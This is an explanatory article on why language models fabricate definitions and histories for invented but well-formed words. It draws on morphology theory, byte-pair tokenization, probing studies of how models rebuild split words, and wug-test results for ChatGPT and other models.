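# Well-formed invented words and confident fabrication in language models

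## Possible words, real words and what counts as fabrication

When a user asks about a newly made-up word, a language model may reply that the word is unfamiliar, or it may supply a definition, a date of discovery and a list of uses in the tone of an encyclopedia. Researchers usually call descriptions of things that do not exist "hallucinations", a broad label for fluent output without factual support. Fabrication is a narrower term for stating specific facts about a made-up word as though the word were established. Many made-up words look real because they follow the language's rules for building words. This resemblance may make fabrication more likely, but few experiments have tested that directly.

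A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. To write, it picks a likely token, adds it to the text and predicts again. *Meaning Beyond Lexicality* (de Varda, Gatti and colleagues, 2024) explains that the network first learns to predict tokens from large collections of text. Developers then train it further on examples and ratings of good replies, so that it answers questions as an assistant. Neither stage gives the model a list of real words to check against. In ordinary documents, a date usually follows "When was it discovered?", so a model trained on them learns to predict a date there, whether or not the thing in question exists.

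### The vocabulary

A coined word is a word that someone has made up, for a test or in passing, and that is not in established use. Some coined words have no meaning. *Creating New Words*, an open textbook page from eCampusOntario, gives the example "vrang", which the writer made up without knowing what it meant. The other forms the writer tried all turned out to have an obscure definition somewhere.

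Unlike "vrang", most coined words contain morphemes, the smallest parts of a word that carry meaning or grammatical function. In "unfriendly", an example from Bauer's *Reflections on English Word-Formation*, "friend" is the core, "-ly" turns it into an adjective, and "un-" makes the adjective negative. Linguists have long known that this definition doesn't fit every case. The "t" in "dramatist" has no meaning of its own, and "song" seems to combine "sing" and "noun" in a single piece. Bauer writes that by the 1990s theorists of morphology no longer thought the classical morpheme tenable, although psycholinguists kept using it and people who study English word-formation still use something very like it. The rough definition is good enough for prefixes and suffixes, which are what make most coined words seem familiar.

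A word is well-formed if it follows the language's rules for combining sounds, letters and morphemes. *Prolegomena to a Theory of Word Formation* (Halle, 1973) gives the example of "trans-form-at-ion-al", whose five morphemes English speakers know cannot go in the order "ion-trans-al-at-form". A string can also satisfy some rules and break others. "Greenen" sounds like English (compare the surname Keenan), but the suffix "-en" makes verbs only from one-syllable adjectives that end in a consonant that obstructs the flow of air, such as "k" or "f". English therefore allows "blacken" and "toughen" but not "greenen".

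Three other terms overlap with "coined word". A pseudoword is a letter string that follows a language's spelling and sound patterns but is not one of its words; de Varda and colleagues give "quocky" and "knackets" as examples. People attach non-random meanings to such strings, although psychologists long treated them as meaningless. A nonce word is a word coined for a linguistic experiment. The best known is "wug", the name of an imaginary creature; children had to supply its plural. A neologism is a recently coined word, whether or not it catches on. "Deglamorize" and "decolonize" follow the same pattern and both appeared in English around the 1940s, but only "decolonize" became a word that most speakers know.

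### Possible and actual words

The form of "deglamorize" doesn't explain why it failed to catch on. Linguists account for such cases by distinguishing the words a language allows from the words its speakers use.

Halle's model separates the potential words of a language from its actual words. In the model, a speaker's knowledge of words includes a list of morphemes, a set of rules for combining them, and a filter. The list and the rules together define the potential words. Some of these, such as "arrivation" and "derival", are missing from English, which has "arrival" and "derivation" instead. Halle stresses that nothing is wrong with the missing words in meaning, grammar or sound. Anyone who meets "arrivation" for the first time will still understand it. The filter marks such words as unavailable for use in sentences, leaving the smaller set of actual words.

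The filter also adds whatever the rules cannot predict, and this function matters more for the problem of fabrication. By rule, "recital" should mean the act of reciting, but it commonly refers to a concert by a soloist. "Transmittal" applies to official documents but not to most other things people transmit. A speaker has to learn such facts one word at a time. The rules supply what all words of a type have in common, such as their word class and general meaning. For example, adding "-hood" to a noun for a kind of person produces an abstract noun for a state, as in "priesthood".

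Aronoff (1974) argued in *Word Structure*, a dissertation that Halle supervised, that an item belongs in the mental lexicon only if something about its form or meaning is arbitrary, so a new word that is regular in every respect need not enter it. His next book, *Word formation in generative grammar* (1976), became a standard reference for the distinction. In a review, *A Decade of Morphology and Word Formation*, Aronoff (1983) even said that morphology should directly describe only the possible words that do not occur, because those are the regular ones. He also described blocking, one reason why a well-formed word may stay out of use. Speakers do not say "beautifulness" because "beauty" already has that meaning, but "bountifulness" is acceptable because "bounty" means something else.

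So a word's absence from a dictionary, or from billions of web pages, is weak evidence that it has no meaning. A tenant who complains of a "fridgeless kitchen" would be understood even if nobody had written the word before. Explaining such a word from its parts is an ordinary language skill, and a model that refused to do it would be a worse model.

Plag, in *Productivity and the mental lexicon*, holds that only actual words can be idiosyncratic. "Knowledgeable" does not mean "able to be knowledged", and speakers know this because the word has a history of use. A merely possible word has no such history, so an explanation of it can draw only on the meaning of its parts. It has no discoverer, year of first description or standard application, and any such detail about a coined word is an invention unless the person who coined it supplied it.

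### One invented word and four replies

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026), a large collection of invented terms and names for testing language models, includes the medical-sounding word "Convulorrhea". The word is a useful example because its form is good but not perfect.

The ending "-rrhea" is easy to recognise. It comes from a Greek word for flow and appears in "diarrhea" and in "rhinorrhea", the medical name for a runny nose. The "o" before it is the usual linking vowel. "Convul-" reminds a reader of "convulsion", but it is a fragment and not a morpheme, since the cut falls in the middle of the Latin root. Jung and Gonen's method produces such fragments by splitting existing words near common prefixes and suffixes and joining the front of one to the back of another. The result is strictly a blend, like "chunnel" from "channel tunnel", and Aronoff reports an argument that blends fall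 outside morphology proper.

The word's meaning is less certain. It could mean a discharge of fluid during convulsions, or an unstoppable run of convulsions, on the model of "logorrhea", an unstoppable run of words. The parts of real medical terms can also mislead. "Gonorrhea" literally means a flow of seed, which is not what the disease is. So a reader can infer from the form only that the word is a noun, that it is probably medical, and that it has a couple of possible meanings.

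Suppose a user asks a model what convulorrhea is. The replies below are made up for illustration, and no model produced them.

The model may reply, "I don't know this word." This is correct and counts as abstention, which means declining to give facts about the word. It differs from the stronger reply that no such word exists, which a model seldom has enough evidence to support. Jung and Gonen call a term non-existent when it has no exact match in a corpus of 3.4 billion documents, but they acknowledge that the productivity of language makes the boundary hard to draw. Their corpus ends in 2023, so a doctor could have coined the word since then.

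The model may offer a guess, such as "I don't recognise this term, but '-rrhea' suggests a flow or discharge and 'convul-' suggests convulsions, so it might mean a discharge during a seizure." This isn't an error either, even if whoever coined the word meant something else by it, because the reply gives an interpretation and the grounds for it without making any claim about medical usage. Jung and Gonen count replies of this type as abstentions.

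Asked about convulorrhea, the model may define convulsions instead without saying so: "It is a sudden, involuntary contraction of the muscles, often due to epilepsy or a high fever." This is true of convulsions, but it is an error here because the user will come away believing that the two words are synonyms. Jung and Gonen call this silent substitution and find it awkward to score, since the facts may well be accurate but concern something other than the term in the question. In one of their examples, a model replaced "deathinducing excitation" with the real term "death-inducing signaling complex". The fault is that the model doesn't tell the user about the substitution. Asking "Did you mean convulsions?" would be helpful, and reading "constantflow element" as "constant flow element" only corrects the spacing.

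Finally, the model may describe theword as if it named a real disorder: "Convulorrhea is a rare disorder of infancy. A French neurologist first described it in 1887, and doctors treat it with mild sedatives." This is fabrication in the full sense, because the model cannot derive a neurologist or a year from the rules of word formation. The reply is also the most dangerous of the four, because the details that make it convincing have no basis.

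Some replies are harder to classify because they fall between a guess and a fabrication. A model might say, flatly, "Convulorrhea is a discharge of fluid during a convulsion." This is a fair reading of the word's parts, and people explain transparent words the same way, as when they say that "fridgeless" means "without a fridge". With a disease name, though, the flat definition also implies that doctors recognise the condition, which is false. Jung and Gonen's scoring treats the reply as a hallucination because it gives information about the term as if it existed, without sufficient caveats. That is defensible, but a failure rate for the question "What does this word mean?" can then mix unmarked interpretations with invented facts. Questions about dates and places mostly avoid this problem, because the parts of a coined word almost never contain the answer.

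### Three claims to keep apart

The suspicion that well-formed invented words lead models to fabricate combines three claims, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the next.

One claim is that a model interprets a word because the word is well formed. Researchers can test this by asking the model to inflect or define a coined word and comparing its answers with people's. Success on this test is not a fault, because a model that can inflect or define "convulorrhea" can also handle real neologisms and technical terms that were rare in its training data.

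A stronger claim is that a model takes a word to be real because the word is well formed. People sometimes do something similar. Aronoff notes that speakers judging novel words are most likely to confuse possible words with actual ones when the words are formed by a very productive process, meaning one that speakers freely use to make new words. He suggests that people are less likely to check such words against their mental lexicon. Whether anything comparable happens in a language model has to be tested separately, because a model has no distinct lexicon of Halle's kind. Any information it has about which words are in use is in the same network that encodes the patterns for building them. The natural tests are to ask the model whether a word is real, and to look in its internal activity for a pattern that distinguishes familiar words from unfamiliar ones.

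The claim that matters most for users is that good form makes a model assert facts about the word. Asserting facts about a word and taking it to exist can each occur without the other. Jung and Gonen have a category for replies that decline to give a date but still presume that the thing is real, such as "it was not released at any particular time". They also found that models often acknowledge that a term does not exist when asked whether it does, but supply details when a different question presupposes that it exists, such as "Where was it discovered?" In that situation, the model may be supplying details because of the question's wording, with the form of the word adding little or nothing.

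A high rate of fabrication about well-formed words therefore does not establish the third claim, because badly formed strings might draw just as many invented facts if the questions were the same. A useful test keeps the question fixed and varies the word. But a better-formed word usually also resembles a particular real word more closely, so if a model confidently describes "convulorrhea", the cause may be the word's construction or simply its likeness to "convulsion".

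## How a model splits an unfamiliar word and puts it back together

A language model receives the invented word "convulorrhea" in pieces. A program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens from a fixed list, the model's vocabulary. Many of these tokens are fragments of words, and most words in a large dictionary are not on the list, so they are split too. The model can interpret a coined word only from its pieces and the surrounding text.

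### Byte-pair encoding

Most current models split words using byte-pair encoding, according to *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Philip Gage published the method in 1994 as a way to compress data, and *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapted it to split words.

To build a vocabulary, developers run the procedure once over a large collection of text. At the start, every word is a row of single characters. The program counts all pairs of neighbours within words, takes the most frequent pair, say "o" and "n", and joins it into a new token, "on", wherever it occurs. Then it counts again, including pairs that contain the new token, so "c" and "on" might later be joined into "con". The program stops after a number of merges chosen by the developers. The vocabulary consists of the original characters plus one new token for each merge. Very frequent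 words end up as single tokens.

To split new text, the tokenizer breaks each word into characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. It doesn't need to count anything. The table below shows this process for the real word "rhinorrhea" and the coined word "convulorrhea", using nine merges invented for illustration.

| Merge | Real word | Coined word |
|---|---|---|
| Start | r h i n o r r h e a | c o n v u l o r r h e a |
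| 1. i + n | r h in o r r h e a | no change |
| 2. o + n | no change | c on v u l o r r h e a |
| 3. o + r | r h in or r h e a | c on v u l or r h e a |
| 4. e + a | r h in or r h ea | c on v u l or r h ea |
| 5. u + l | no change | c on v ul or r h ea |
| 6. c + on | no change | con v ul or r h ea |
| 7. v + ul | no change | con vul or r h ea |
| 8. r + h | rh in or rh ea | con vul or rh ea |
| 9. rh + ea | rh in or rhea | con vul or rhea |

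Each word becomes four tokens, and nothing in those tokens marks one of the words as real. Both splits also break up the suffix "-rrhea". The merge of "o" and "r" comes early in the list, so the suffix's first "r" joins the preceding "o" in the token "or", an English word unrelated to either disease.

If no merge applies to a string, such as "xqzv", it stays split into single letters. Current tokenizers usually start from bytes, the units in which computers store characters, so they can split any string in any script. Many older systems replaced every unlisted word with an "unknown" marker. The marker was a crude warning of invented words, since it also replaced rare real ones, but byte-pair encoding gives no such warning.

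### Splitting as a sign of novelty

A split is only a weak hint that a word is invented, because although common words stay whole, most real words are split too. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, merged three English word lists into 338,850 candidates. Only 8,933 of them (2.6%) are single tokens for Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta. For Google's Gemma 2, which has a much larger vocabulary, the figure is 28,006 (8.3%). One of the lists comes from raw web counts and surely includes names and misspellings, but removing those would still leave most real words split.

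A split is weak evidence that a word is coined. Llama 2's tokenizer splits 97.4% of the listed words. Suppose it splits every coined word, and a word comes either from the list or from a set of coined words. Learning that the tokenizer splits the word then multiplies the odds that the word is coined by 1/0.974, or about 1.03.

A split is more informative in running text, because a small number of common words make up most of what people write. Nair and Resnik's *Words, Subwords, and Morphemes* (2023) found that the tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, split only 5% of the words in a set of newspaper articles and stories. Leaving out words like "the" raised this to 11%. A split therefore suggests that a word is uncommon, but people who ask a model what a word means are mostly asking about uncommon words anyway.

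The number of pieces doesn't help much either in judging whether a word is suspect. Nair and Resnik trained simple models, which predict each token from the few before it, and measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives a piece of text. Words split into two, three and four tokens had about the same surprisal, well above that of unsplit words. When the same kind of model used morphemes instead, surprisal rose with each additional piece. Large language models may behave differently, but there is no obvious reason to treat a word in four tokens as more suspect than a word in two.

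A coined word can even escape splitting. In the example above, "vul" is a single token although it is not an English word.

### Splits that miss the morphemes

Because byte-pair encoding uses only frequency, it often splits words inside morphemes. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "decomposition" into "dec|om|position". The GPT tokenizer splits the technical term "swappiness" into "sw|appiness", so the second piece is most of "happiness" and neither piece is "swap".

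Two invented words may look equally well-formed to a person, while the model receives a useful suffix from one and only meaningless pieces from the other. *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) gives two Italian examples from GPT-4o. The model's tokenizer splits "mesetta" into "mes|etta", which keeps the diminutive suffix intact, but it splits "silargloipe" into "sil|arg|lo|ipe", where no piece has a recognisable meaning. The paper also cites a French case from earlier work by Haslett. Models misjudged "entrons" as unlike "portons" and "sortons", although all three end in "-ons", because the tokenizer had absorbed that ending into the token "rons".

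*Superbizarre Is Not Superb* (Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze, 2021) was the first study of how this splitting affects a model's interpretation of derived words, which are built with prefixes and suffixes. The study used BERT, a 2018 Google model that analyses text but does not write replies. BERT's tokenizer works much like byte-pair encoding.

On one account, a model can either store the meaning of a derived word during training or compute it from the word's pieces. BERT has a single token for "stabilize" and stores its meaning there. It splits "mobilize" into "mob|ili|ze", but the word occurs 6,904 times in the English Wikipedia, BERT's main training text, so the network can learn what that sequence of tokens means. "Templatize" never occurs there, so BERT has to compute its meaning from "te|mp|lat|ize", in which "template" is no longer recognisable.

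The experiment compared ordinary BERT with DelBERT, a version with the same vocabulary that split words between stems, prefixes and suffixes. Both models were given a derived word on its own and had to predict its source in three separate tasks: good or bad Amazon reviews, physics or computer science papers, and entertainment or discussion forums on Reddit. DelBERT scored higher on F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, in all three, with 0.639 against 0.624 for the reviews, 0.723 against 0.700 for the papers, and 0.701 against 0.664 for the forums. These gaps are small, but the task is hard even for people, who got only 71% to 78% right on samples of the same words.

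DelBERT's advantage came from words that occurred 500 times or fewer. On more frequent words, ordinary BERT did about as well or better. A coined word has no stored meaning, so it belongs with the rare words, where the split mattered. For example, ordinary BERT split "overseasoned" into "overseas|oned", which hides "season" and adds an association with foreign countries. It gave the correct answer, a bad review, an average probability of 0.22, while DelBERT gave it 0.96. "Superbizarre" similarly picks up an association with "superb".

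Batsuren, Vylomova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Subword Tokenization*, found the same tendency in four models of BERT's type. They call a split "alien" if at least two of its pieces are unrelated to the word's meaning. The models had to judge whether a definition fitted a word. The wrong definitions belonged to similar-looking words; for example, "mouther" was paired with "a wind from the south", the definition of "souther". Average accuracy was 95% for single-token words, 74% for words split along their morphemes and 69% for alien splits. Each group contains different words, so some of the gap may reflect differences in how rare the words are. Hofmann and colleagues avoided this problem by splitting the same word in both ways.

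In another example from Batsuren and colleagues, a BERT-type model correctly classified "a person is jogging" as following from a sentence about a woman who jogs. When they replaced "jogs" with "embogs" and "jogging" with "shogging", the model still gave a probability of 0.84 that the second sentence followed from the first. Its tokenizer splits "jogging" into "j|ogging", so the overlap with "shogging" may have caused the error.

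Evidence from newer and larger models points the other way. In *Evaluating Morphological Alignment of Tokenizers in 70 Languages*, Arnett, Hudspeth and O'Connor (2025) tested whether models do better on standard tasks when their tokenizers respect morpheme boundaries. The match with morphemes explained at most 2.4% of the variation in scores, and a closer match went with slightly worse results. The conflict with the earlier findings is smaller than it seems, because standard tasks consist mostly of frequent words, for which Hofmann and colleagues also found no benefit.

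Arabic builds many words by fitting the consonants of a root into a pattern. *Morphemes Without Borders* (Alakeel, Qwaider and colleagues, 2026) combined 20 made-up roots with five patterns each and asked seven models to produce the resulting words, along with words from real roots. GPT-4 came second overall, even though its tokenizer splits Arabic words into more than three tokens on average and only 23% of the splits fall on a morpheme boundary. Fanar, an Arabic model whose tokenizer takes account of morphemes, failed to generalise to the made-up roots. GPT-4's result shows that a capable model can build well-formed new words even when its tokenizer splits words in the wrong places. But the two models differ in much more than their tokenizers, so the comparison doesn't show that such splits are harmless.

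Zheng and colleagues tested models on the same text while changing only how it was split. Any text can be split in many ways besides the one the tokenizer produces, and models almost never see the others in training. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct kept 93.4% of its usual performance across 20 English benchmarks when the text was split at random, and 90.8% when it was split into single characters. OLMo-2-7B-Instruct kept only 73.1% with random splits.

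English is a favourable case. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, repeated the test in 27 languages. On average, Llama-3.1-8B lost 23.7% of its usual performance, Qwen3-8B 11.4% and Gemma-3-12B 9.9%. The losses were largest in languages whose words the tokenizers already cut into many pieces.

Both studies split ordinary text into unfamiliar pieces, so the model can recover by finding words it already knows, which it can't do with a coined word. Zheng and colleagues also report signs that models treat oddly split text as if it contained spelling mistakes. If a model did the same with a coined word, it might read it as the nearest real word, which could explain some of the silent substitutions that Jung and Gonen describe.

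### Detokenization

To recover a word, a model has to combine its pieces. Each token enters the model as a vector, a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers then updates. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. In models that write text, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. The vector for "con" therefore can't contain anything about "rhea", and the pieces of "con|vul|or|rhea" can first be combined at the last token. The early layers combine them there into one representation, a process called detokenization.

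Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, first tested whether the vector of a word's last token reflects that the word is real. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens from a collection of old books. For comparison, they made nonwords by shuffling the tokens among the words while keeping each token in a typical position, so that "ing" remained an ending. They ran the words and nonwords through Llama2-7B, a 32-layer model, and trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's internal activity. The probe labelled each new vector based on the four most similar vectors with known labels.

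The probe did little better than chance (50%) in the first layers. Its accuracy climbed between layers 2 and 6, peaked at 89% at layer 13, and then declined. Three other models showed the same pattern.

The probe might only have detected which tokens often occur together. To check this, Kaplan and colleagues moved it to the second-to-last token of words with at least three tokens, and accuracy fell to 61%. They conclude that the signal depends on the word being complete. The drop supports this conclusion but doesn't prove it, because the earlier position also provides less evidence about which tokens occur together. In a three-token word, the second token completes only one pair of adjacent tokens, while the third completes a second pair.

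The probe's mistakes bear directly on whether good form makes a coined word seem real. It mistook nonwords such as "nonwith" and "quadruropic" for words, and Kaplan and colleagues say such nonwords typically resemble real words closely. "Nonwith" combines a real prefix with a real word, though English does not allow the combination. "Quadruropic" looks like a technical adjective. The probe also rejected rare or complex real words, such as "Unitarianism".

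Kaplan and colleagues also tested the probe on strings from the ARC Nonword Database, which psychologists compiled in 2002 for reading experiments. These strings look plausible to people, but the probe separated them from real words more accurately than it separated the shuffled tokens. The evidence above had suggested that more plausible nonwords would be harder to detect.

The two results may concern different kinds of plausibility. The ARC strings are single syllables that follow English spelling and sound patterns, and most contain no prefix or suffix. The shuffled nonwords often look less like English words to a person, but they consist of the same tokens as the real words, in similar positions, and some of those tokens are real prefixes and endings. If the probe responds to familiar tokens in familiar places, the shuffled strings should be harder for it.

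The probe could also have relied on differences in length or choice of tokens, because the real words in the test were mostly long and the ARC strings are short. The shuffled strings did not have these differences, and Kaplan and colleagues take the result as a sign that their method removed such biases. A fair test would keep the length and number of tokens fixed and vary only whether the pieces are morphemes that can go together. Until someone runs that test, "nonwith" and "quadruropic" are suggestive examples without a measured error rate.

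Kaplan and colleagues next tested whether the last token's vector identifies the whole word. They took words that are normally a single token, such as "cats", and split them into pieces, such as "ca|ts". At each layer, they checked which vocabulary entry was closest to the vector of the last piece, "ts". For 93.2% of the words, the closest entry was the original word at some layer. They also tried typing errors, such as "develoment" for "development", which was split into "de|vel|oment". The last token's vector still matched the correctly spelled word at some layer in 66% of cases. This helps when a user mistypes. The same process could also move a coined word's vector towards that of a similar real word, but the experiment did not use coined words.

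Words that the tokenizer always splits have no vocabulary entry to compare with, so the researchers copied the last token's vector into a new prompt that told the model to repeat a word, and checked whether the model wrote the original. It did so up to 64% of the time with vectors from layers 5 to 7. The model reproduced 77.4% of the words from at least one layer.

Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the missing words may not be in the model's "inner lexicon", a store of words larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary. That is a natural reading, but a failure to repeat a word could also come from the method, since the model was not trained with such vectors as input. Success doesn't prove that a word is stored either, because a model might assemble a coined word's pieces well enough to write them out again, just as a person can repeat "vrang". Testing the same prompt on coined words would show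 how much of the 77.4% depends on the word being stored.

The feed-forward networks seem to supply much of the whole-word information. Kaplan and colleagues also tested forced splits such as "eat|ing" after removing only the feed-forward outputs that matched the whole word, about 5% of the total. The share of words they could recover fell from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of random outputs had almost no effect. They also split the names of countries and asked for the capitals. The model answered correctly 88% of the time, but only 41% once they removed the outputs that matched the country's name. Removing random outputs lowered accuracy to 74%. So a model that cannot put a name back together also loses access to much of its information about the thing named.

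### Two stages at layer 1

Busigin and Pinter traced the process to particular parts of the model. They too started with single-token words and split each into two tokens. They measured canonicity, the similarity between the vector at the end of the split word and the vector for the unsplit word, both taken near the top of the model. High canonicity means that the model has rebuilt the word.

A model can recognize a word from some splits but not others, and splits at morpheme boundaries don't always work better. After "ad|vanced", Llama2-7B predicts much the same continuations as after "advanced" in one piece, such as "technology". After "advance|d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had begun the word "draft" or "diet". It also handles "sh|own" but not "show|n", so in both pairs the split at the morpheme boundary fails. A single letter at the end may be a poor clue that the word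 is continuing.

Busigin and Pinter used activation patching to find where successes and failures diverge. They ran the model on two split words, copied one component's output from the successful run into the failed one, and measured how far the result moved towards the successful word. A score of 100% would mean that the copied output moved the result all the way.

Busigin and Pinter built two sets of pairs. In one, the words share their last token, as in "po|or", which succeeds, and "err|or", which fails. Any difference at the last token must then come from the token before it. Copying the attention output at layer 1 closed 53% of the gap, more than any other single component. (They count from zero, so layer 1 is the model's second layer.) The other set used ordinary two-word sequences, such as "the cat" and "a cat", and the same step closed only about 6% of the gap. Attention at this layer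 also moves information between words, but it matters far more within a split word.

The words in the other set share their first token. "Folder" and "food" can both begin with the token "fo", but the model rebuilds "folder" well and "food" badly. Attention carries nearly the same information from "fo" in both cases, and copying its output closed only 1% of the gap. Copying the output of the layer 1 feed-forward network closed 53%.

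They infer from this that the process has two stages. Attention first sends a signal about the earlier token to the last one, and the feed-forward network then combines it with the last token's vector. Longer words need more layers because the tokens in the middle pass information along. The two stages appeared in all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested, although the depth varied. Models that encode the relative distance between tokens mostly finished within the first five layers or so, while models that encode only absolute positions took five to ten.

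Kaplan and colleagues describe the feed-forward networks as retrieving a stored word. Busigin and Pinter gradually strengthened and weakened the output of the layer-1 network and found that canonicity changed smoothly, without the sudden step they would expect from a lookup. They conclude that the network composes the word by a continuous transformation. The difference matters for coined words because a lookup might leave a detectable gap when a word has no entry, whereas a continuous process would produce some vector for "convulorrhea" as readily as for "convulsion". Any sign of unfamiliarity would then have to come from that vector or from later layers. The experiment supports composition for words that the model knows, and extending that conclusion to coined words is a guess.

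Busigin and Pinter also showed that a model's early layers can be used to predict whether it will rebuild a word. They ranked splits by canonicity and used the difference between the average vectors of the best and worst fifths as a scoring direction. Leaving out the middle 60% made the task easier. For Llama2-7B, the predictor reached an AUROC of 0.94 on isolated words and 0.97 on words in sentences. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across the twelve models, AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in sentences.

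All these results come from words that have a single-token form, because canonicity is measured by comparison with that form. Busigin and Pinter acknowledge that rare words, technical terms and many names have no such form, and that detokenization probably matters most for them. Coined words are even harder to study, because the model has no earlier representation to rebuild and it is unclear what success would mean. A low score for "convulorrhea" would not necessarily mean that the word is new, because the predictor learned to give low scores to failed splits of familiar words like "show|n".

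## Wug tests: inflecting and deriving words that do not exist

The experiments on detokenization mostly used words that appeared in the model's training data, so they don't show whether a model can handle a word it has never seen. One way to test this is to ask the model to inflect an unfamiliar word or derive another word from it. Inflection produces forms of the same word, such as "listened" from "listen", while derivation produces a new word, such as "listener". Psychologists have used invented words since the 1950s to test whether speakers have learned such patterns or only a list of words, and researchers now give language models the same kind of test.

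### Berko's experiment

In *The Child's Learning of English Morphology* (1958), Jean Berko asked whether young children have rules for building words. She tested them with invented words such as "gutch", because a child who says a real plural like "witches" may have memorised it. A child who produces "gutches" can't have memorised it and must be drawing on something more general than a memory of the word.

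Berko showed picture cards to children aged four to seven and to 12 adults, whose answers she used as the standard for judging the children's. One card showed a bird-like creature. She said "This is a wug", then pointed to a picture of two and let the child finish the sentence "There are two...". She used other cards to elicit past tenses, possessives, or a name for a man whose job is to "zib".

Berko found that 91% of the children said "wugs". The same share could say "glasses", but only 36% could form the plural of "tass", a word she had modelled on "glass". Most of the others left it unchanged, as in "one tass, two tass". These children knew the word "glasses" but could not yet extend its pattern to a new word, which a test using only real words would not have shown.

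The children found derivation harder than inflection. All the adults called a man who zibs a "zibber", but only 11% of the children did, and many offered a real word such as "clown" or "acrobat" instead. The adults didn't always follow the most general pattern either. For the past tense of "gling", 75% said "glang" or "glung", on the model of "rang" and "clung", although only about ten English verbs work this way.

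Berko also reasoned that a speaker who had only memorised words might refuse to answer, having never heard of a wug. The children answered willingly, and Berko took this as evidence that they used rules. Refusing therefore counts as a failure on a wug test, though it would be a good reply to a question about who discovered the wug.

### ChatGPT in four languages

*Counting the Bugs in ChatGPT's Wugs* (Weissweiler, Hofmann and colleagues, 2023) tested the version of GPT-3.5 that ran ChatGPT in June 2023. The paper accepted any of the five answers that people gave most often, except in Turkish, where only one answer is possible. The table gives ChatGPT's best score across six kinds of prompt, the score of the best system built for inflection, and how much one person agreed with the others on average.

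| Language | Task | Nonce words | ChatGPT | Best special system | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Past tense of verbs | 50 | 83% | 100% | 88% |
| German | Plural of nouns | 174 | 89% | 94% | 88% |
| Tamil | Past tense of verbs | 123 | 43% | 63% | 44% |
| Turkish | Object form of nouns | 10 | 59% | 68% | not measured |

On three harder Turkish tasks, which required turning one inflected form into another, ChatGPT's best average was 33%.

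People are a fairer comparison for ChatGPT than the specialized systems, which had trained on up to 10,000 examples of the task being tested. ChatGPT fell far behind those systems, as Weissweiler and colleagues stress, but it matched the average person in German and Tamil and came close in English. The Tamil result means little, because only five speakers supplied the answers and they often disagreed.

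ChatGPT wrongly gave "did" as the past tense of the invented verb "dedo", "blushed" for "blus" and "fried" for "fride". Each answer is the correct past tense of a common real word that looks like the invented one. Weissweiler and colleagues call this real word bias. It resembles the silent substitutions in Jung and Gonen's data.

The researchers suggest that the prompt leads ChatGPT to a point in its representation space, and that if a real word lies close to that point, the model produces a form of that word rather than attaching an ending to a stem. The bias toward real words was strongest in English and German, the two languages with the most training data, where real words would fill the space more densely. This explanation fits the errors, but nobody looked inside the model to check it. The design of the English test also made such errors more likely, because the researchers had created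 each nonce verb by changing one or two letters of a real irregular verb. The number of tokens in a nonce word made no significant difference.

### Long words in Turkish and Finnish

A single Turkish word can express what takes English a whole phrase. "Hayallerimdekileri", for example, consists of a root and six suffixes and means roughly "the ones in my dreams", as the object of a verb. *Evaluating Morphological Compositional Generalization in Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Circi and colleagues, 2024) used such words to test GPT-4, Gemini 1.5, Qwen 2.5 and, in Turkish only, Aya-23. Each model received a root and a shuffled list of suffixes and had to build a correct word from them. In half of the tests, the researchers replaced the root with an invented one that takes the same endings and told the model what it meant, for example that "ihek" means "emek", the Turkish word for labour.

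GPT-4 did best but was far behind native speakers. In Turkish, it trailed them by 43 percentage points with real roots and 51 with invented ones. In Finnish, the gaps were 41 and 49 points. Most of the gap was therefore present even with real roots. The main difficulty seems to have been putting the suffixes in order, since scores fell almost to zero for the longest words and rose by up to 20 points when the prompt listed the suffixes in the right order. Invented roots also lowered GPT-4's score by about 10 points, while native speakers' scores fell by 3 points in Turkish and 1.7 in Finnish.

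GPT-4 also made different kinds of errors with invented roots. When it failed with a real Turkish root, 69% of its wrong answers were still grammatical words, but they usually didn't follow the instructions, for example because they contained suffixes that were not on the list. With invented roots, only 21% of the wrong answers were grammatical. Ismayilzada and colleagues connect this to real word bias, since a model can fall back on a familiar word only when the root is real.

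In another task, the models judged whether a given form was grammatical. When an invented Turkish root had one suffix, 64% of GPT-4's errors were rejections of correct forms. The researchers suspect that longer words are easier to judge because the order of the suffixes shows whether the form is correct. Alternatively, GPT-4 may sometimes have rejected a form because it didn't recognise the root, even though the prompt had defined it. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but the second would mean that unfamiliarity can affect a model's answers even when the task treats the word as ordinary.

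All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores do not show what current models can do.

### Speakers, grammar and matching scores

Plurals are easier than long Turkish words, and later chat models formed them as well as people did. In *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025) tested 160 people and six models on 30 invented nouns in each of four languages. In a typical English item, a "sottle" appears in someone's garden and another one joins it the next day, so the answer is "sottles".

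The average person scored 84.8% in English, 90.9% in Catalan, 94.8% in Greek and 95.7% in Spanish. GPT-4, DeepSeek, Grok 3 and Mistral all scored 100% in Spanish, and Mistral also scored 100% in English. BERT, which does not write replies, failed almost completely. Without BERT, the models as a group did not differ significantly from people except in English, where they did better. Some people showed real word bias by turning "fomputer" into "computer", an error that Pantelidou and colleagues did not find among the models' English answers.

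The study also tested whether grammatical complexity or number of speakers better explains why models do better in some languages than in others. Complexity was scored from a database of the world's languages. The number of speakers stood in for the amount of training text, which the developers don't publish. The number of speakers predicted accuracy better, with an Akaike information criterion (a measure of fit on which lower is better) of 277.9, compared with 290.7 for complexity.

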